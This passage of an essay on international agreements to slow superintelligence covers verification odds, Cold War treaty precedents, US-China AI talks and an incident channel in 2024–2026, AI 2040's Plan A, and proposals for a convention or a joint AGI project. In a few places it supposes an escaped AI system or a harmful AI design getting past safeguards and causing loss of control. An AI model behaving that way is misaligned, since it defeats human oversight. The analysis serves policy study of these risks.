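The parties could lower the limit regularly, but eventually it would cover computers that universities and ordinary companies use. They could also restrict research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that does both, with limits on training, chip tracking and bans on dangerous research. A ban on research is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a better algorithm may fit on a few pages. Limits on computing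 power are therefore better at delaying superintelligence by several years than at preventing it indefinitely.

### How reliable verification must be

The third premise is that states can verify compliance "well enough", but the chance of detection this requires depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth 60 to a state. Cheating is worth 100 if it goes undetected and 20 if the other side finds out, because the agreement then collapses. Cheating is the better choice only if the chance of detection is below 50%. But if undetected cheating brought a decisive strategic advantage worth 1,000, it would be the better choice unless the chance of detection was at least 96%. The people who most fear that superintelligence will bring domination therefore have the most reason to require strict verification.

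Several imperfect methods together could reach that standard. If six independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it about 98% of the time. But they would also produce more false alarms. If each method had a 5% chance of a false alarm in any year, the chance of at least one that year would be 26%. If the rival cheated in one year out of 20, it would have done nothing wrong in about five out of six of the years with an alarm.

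Someone would then have to decide whether missing chips were an accounting error or part of a secret project. A false accusation could restart the race, but overlooking real cheating could let the rival win it. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on how to respond to a suspected violation, starting with an extra inspection rather than an accusation. Evidence of cheating is useful only if it arrives before the cheating state has built superintelligence.

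### What Cold War agreements achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union traded little and planned for war with each other, yet they made many agreements about their most dangerous weapons. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the 1967 war in the Middle East, Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the area. The hotline probably prevented a misunderstanding, though nobody can know whether the misunderstanding would have led to war.

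American experience with China is less encouraging, because a hotline works only if someone with authority answers it. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The best precedent for verification is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's country. Some of the missiles could have reached their targets within minutes, so removing them gave leaders more time to check a warning. But verification can expose a violation without stopping it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

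It is harder to tell how much such treaties reduced the risk of nuclear war. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, but the end of the Cold War explains much of the fall. Better relations helped produce both the treaties and the cuts.

A treaty can also make people feel safer while the danger grows. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Countries that believed the promise had less reason to prepare defences. States can reduce this risk by keeping their defences and tests in place after signing, and by relying on a promise only as far as they can check it.

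Missiles are large, slow to build and useless to civilians, whereas a germ laboratory can make medicines as a cover for weapons work. AI resembles missiles in needing scarce, expensive hardware, but a small team can work on its algorithms out of sight, as it could with germs. This suggests that a limit on chips could work about as well as the missile treaty did for some years, but that a ban on research would face the same problems as the Biological Weapons Convention.

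Sharing safety methods also has a precedent. In 1962 an American official publicly described coded locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. Such locks made a Soviet accident less likely without making a Soviet attack more effective. Some AI safety methods, such as better ways to secure model weights against criminals, would be similar, but others would also improve the rival's products.

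### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It also objected to losing its veto and suspected that inspectors would be spies. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

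Guerreschi, in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"*, proposes trying again with an open assembly of governments instead of the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. This would avoid the veto but would not settle the dispute over who should disarm first. The side that disarmed first would give up its main protection before knowing whether the other would follow.

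An AI treaty could begin with a small step. Each state might put a tenth of its chips under inspection, wait for the other to do the same, and then continue. A state that stopped halfway would have gained little. This works for chips because there are millions of them. It works less well for a secret algorithm, which a state cannot reveal a tenth at a time or take back once revealed.

### What the United States and China have agreed

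In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their statement addressed a real danger, but it may have changed little in practice, because it included no inspections and the United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no second round followed. Trump and Xi held their first meeting of 2026 in May, but regular AI talks did not begin until September. China's commerce ministry said the first of these talks was part of that month's trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

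The two governments formalized this during Xi's state visit to Washington later in September, when they announced a continuing dialogue on AI, with another round due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The memorandum might do more to prevent a war than the AI channel, since many dangerous incidents would involve ships and aircraft rather than software.

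Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an AI incident. Yang (2026) writes in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that the incident channel amounted to an open line between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff. Neither man is an AI specialist, and a warning about an escaped system would have to pass through them to reach engineers who could act on it, when hours might matter. In mid-November, EconoTimes still could not find out who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

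Yang thinks the Cold War hotline is the wrong model for most AI risks, because a few states control all nuclear weapons while AI spreads through companies and private users everywhere. He would prefer something like an early-warning system for disease. This would suit open-weight models better than a hotline between two leaders, since a hospital in Brazil or a bank in South Korea might be the first to see an attack.

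The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he also expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the leaders agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". That agreement is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

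The Chinese account of the meeting was vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention an agreement about military decisions. Neither side has explained how the military pledge will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Even if both governments meant the same thing, neither could easily check whether the other's weapons complied. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

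Wider agreements have made less progress with the two leading powers. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

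The American government is likely to resist global rules on AI. At Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Stan quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China has less to lose by supporting global rules, because rules that slowed the most advanced laboratories would mainly slow American ones.

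These meetings are good evidence that both governments are willing to talk about AI. Evidence that the meetings lowered the risk would have to come from what laboratories and armies did afterward. For example, one government might warn the other about a dangerous flaw in time to repair it, or a company might hold back a model that failed a jointly agreed test. No such case had become public by early December, but the channel was only ten weeks old, and a successful warning might stay secret.

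### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for slowing AI comes from the AI Futures Project. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes its scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* outlines the main steps:

1. The United States and China declare their computing power, and the whole world pauses new training runs.
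2. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency". Leading companies reveal their algorithms and give others access to their models, but do not publish the weights.
3. Each country builds new data centres where its rival could quickly seize them. China's go to Canada and America's to Mongolia.
4. As alignment research improves, AI helps with further research and with government. People eventually hand over control to AI, once they are certain that it is fully aligned.

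The third step discourages cheating. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its computers rather than lose them. America would likewise destroy its own computers in Mongolia rather than lose them. The plan's name for this is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". It resembles deterrence by sabotage, except that both sides consent to it and the data centres are far from their main cities.

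According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The governments would move these chips to licensed sites that the other country's auditors could inspect. Equipment to monitor what the chips were doing would take another year or two to develop. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, the untraced 1.5% would be 300,000 chips, though they would probably not all belong to one state.

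The plan does not recommend a permanent pause, partly because of this possible hidden stock. A secret project with 100,000 chips could overtake everyone if legal research had stopped, but would be far behind if legal research continued with millions of chips. The AI Futures Project also thinks that even a well-run pause could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and lead to another dangerous race. Supporters of a longer pause can reply that continued research creates the knowledge a secret project needs.

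Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that the plan creates "dry tinder" because it allows a huge stock of chips to build up, which their owners could quickly use to improve AI if the rules failed. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* accepts that a version with fewer chips might answer this objection and be easier to enforce. Mutual destruction of the two countries' computers would help only if it worked at once. If one country's computers survived and the other's did not, the collapse of the deal would create a decisive lead, and each side would have a reason to strike first.

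The plan also assumes that the American government acts in the best interests of the country and the world. The AI Futures Project expects the leading American companies to strongly oppose the deal because it would cost them power. The deal could fail even if both governments kept it. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project worries most that a harmful AI design would get past all the safeguards. It is uncertain about the outcome, but thinks that a well-run Plan A would probably prevent both loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power.

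### A convention and a joint project

Other proposals leave the terms of a deal until later. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, suggests agreeing now on a threshold that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion. The threshold would be based on technical benchmarks, and a panel of experts would confirm when AI had crossed it. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and call a global convention. The plan depends on other nations also pausing in ways that outsiders can verify. The convention would decide questions such as who may claim resources in space, what rights AI systems should have, and how to keep democracy safe once machines replace soldiers.

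This requires much less of governments today than Plan A does. If the United States has a lead of four to eight months, a one-month pause would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. Waiting also lets negotiators deliberate with the help of more advanced AI, and lets everyone see more clearly what they are negotiating about.

But a month is short. The delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 took almost four months and represented only a few states with a common language. The conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 took two months, even though the great powers had prepared a draft. Companies would also have a strong incentive to persuade the panel that AI had not quite reached the threshold. If the explosion was fast, a late decision could come after one side had gained a decisive advantage. A convention would have a better chance of success if governments agreed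 on drafts beforehand, which would remove some of the benefit of waiting.

A joint project would go further by having several countries build AGI together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes one based on Intelsat, the US-led international consortium that built communications satellites. The United States would have 52% of the votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, while major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and its leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

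These protections would make it harder for one government to steal the system or use it for a coup, but the United States, with 52% of the votes, could still win every ordinary decision alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* acknowledges that such a project is less likely to include China than one run by the UN, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. A joint project of the United States and its allies would mostly replace a race between companies with a race between blocs, and China might see it as much like an American project with more money.

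### Leaks, lost leverage and global power

Verification requires states to reveal things they would rather hide. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares four arrangements, from sharing all research to shutting large-scale research down. Full sharing gives outsiders the best chance to find safety problems but makes it impossible to keep algorithms secret. Filtering out the sensitive parts protects some secrets but leaves outsiders less informed. A shutdown avoids this trade-off, since there are no new algorithms to protect, but it stops research that might make AI safer.

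A rival could also use the information to prepare an attack. It could pick targets from a complete list of data centres, and its inspectors could plant listening devices during visits. Sharing only what is needed to check a particular rule would reduce the danger. An inspector checking a limit on computing power, for example, needs to know how much a data centre has computed, but not the algorithm it used. Many secrets will leak through spies and departing employees anyway, so a government should compare the leaks a treaty would cause with those it already suffers.

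American critics may also worry about giving up an advantage that could force China to accept better terms. The draft agreement on superintelligence acknowledges that it would cede America's technological lead, but considers racing more dangerous. If that lead is likely to shrink, waiting for a better deal could produce a worse one, because the United States would have less leverage. The AI Futures Project expects China to accept Plan A largely because China is behind. Being behind may also make Chinese officials fear that the United States will accept inspections, learn what it wants about Chinese laboratories, and then leave the agreement still ahead. A treaty that relaxed export controls in stages as China complied would give both sides something to lose by leaving.

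A body strong enough to stop every secret AI project might itself become a danger. It would know where the world's advanced chips were, have the right to enter data centres, and perhaps control the only legal superintelligence. Whoever took it over could make their rule permanent. The draft agreement concedes that it would open some paths to authoritarian rule, but judges the risk to be lower than on the current course.

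Governments could limit the body's power by letting it count chips and report violations without giving it an army or an AI of its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency works roughly like this. Its inspectors report to member states and the UN Security Council, which decide what to do. The agency has too little power to take over the world, but it also could not stop North Korea from expelling its inspectors in 2002 and testing a nuclear weapon four years later. An AI agency with equally limited powers would depend on the United States and China to act on its reports, including reports of their own violations.
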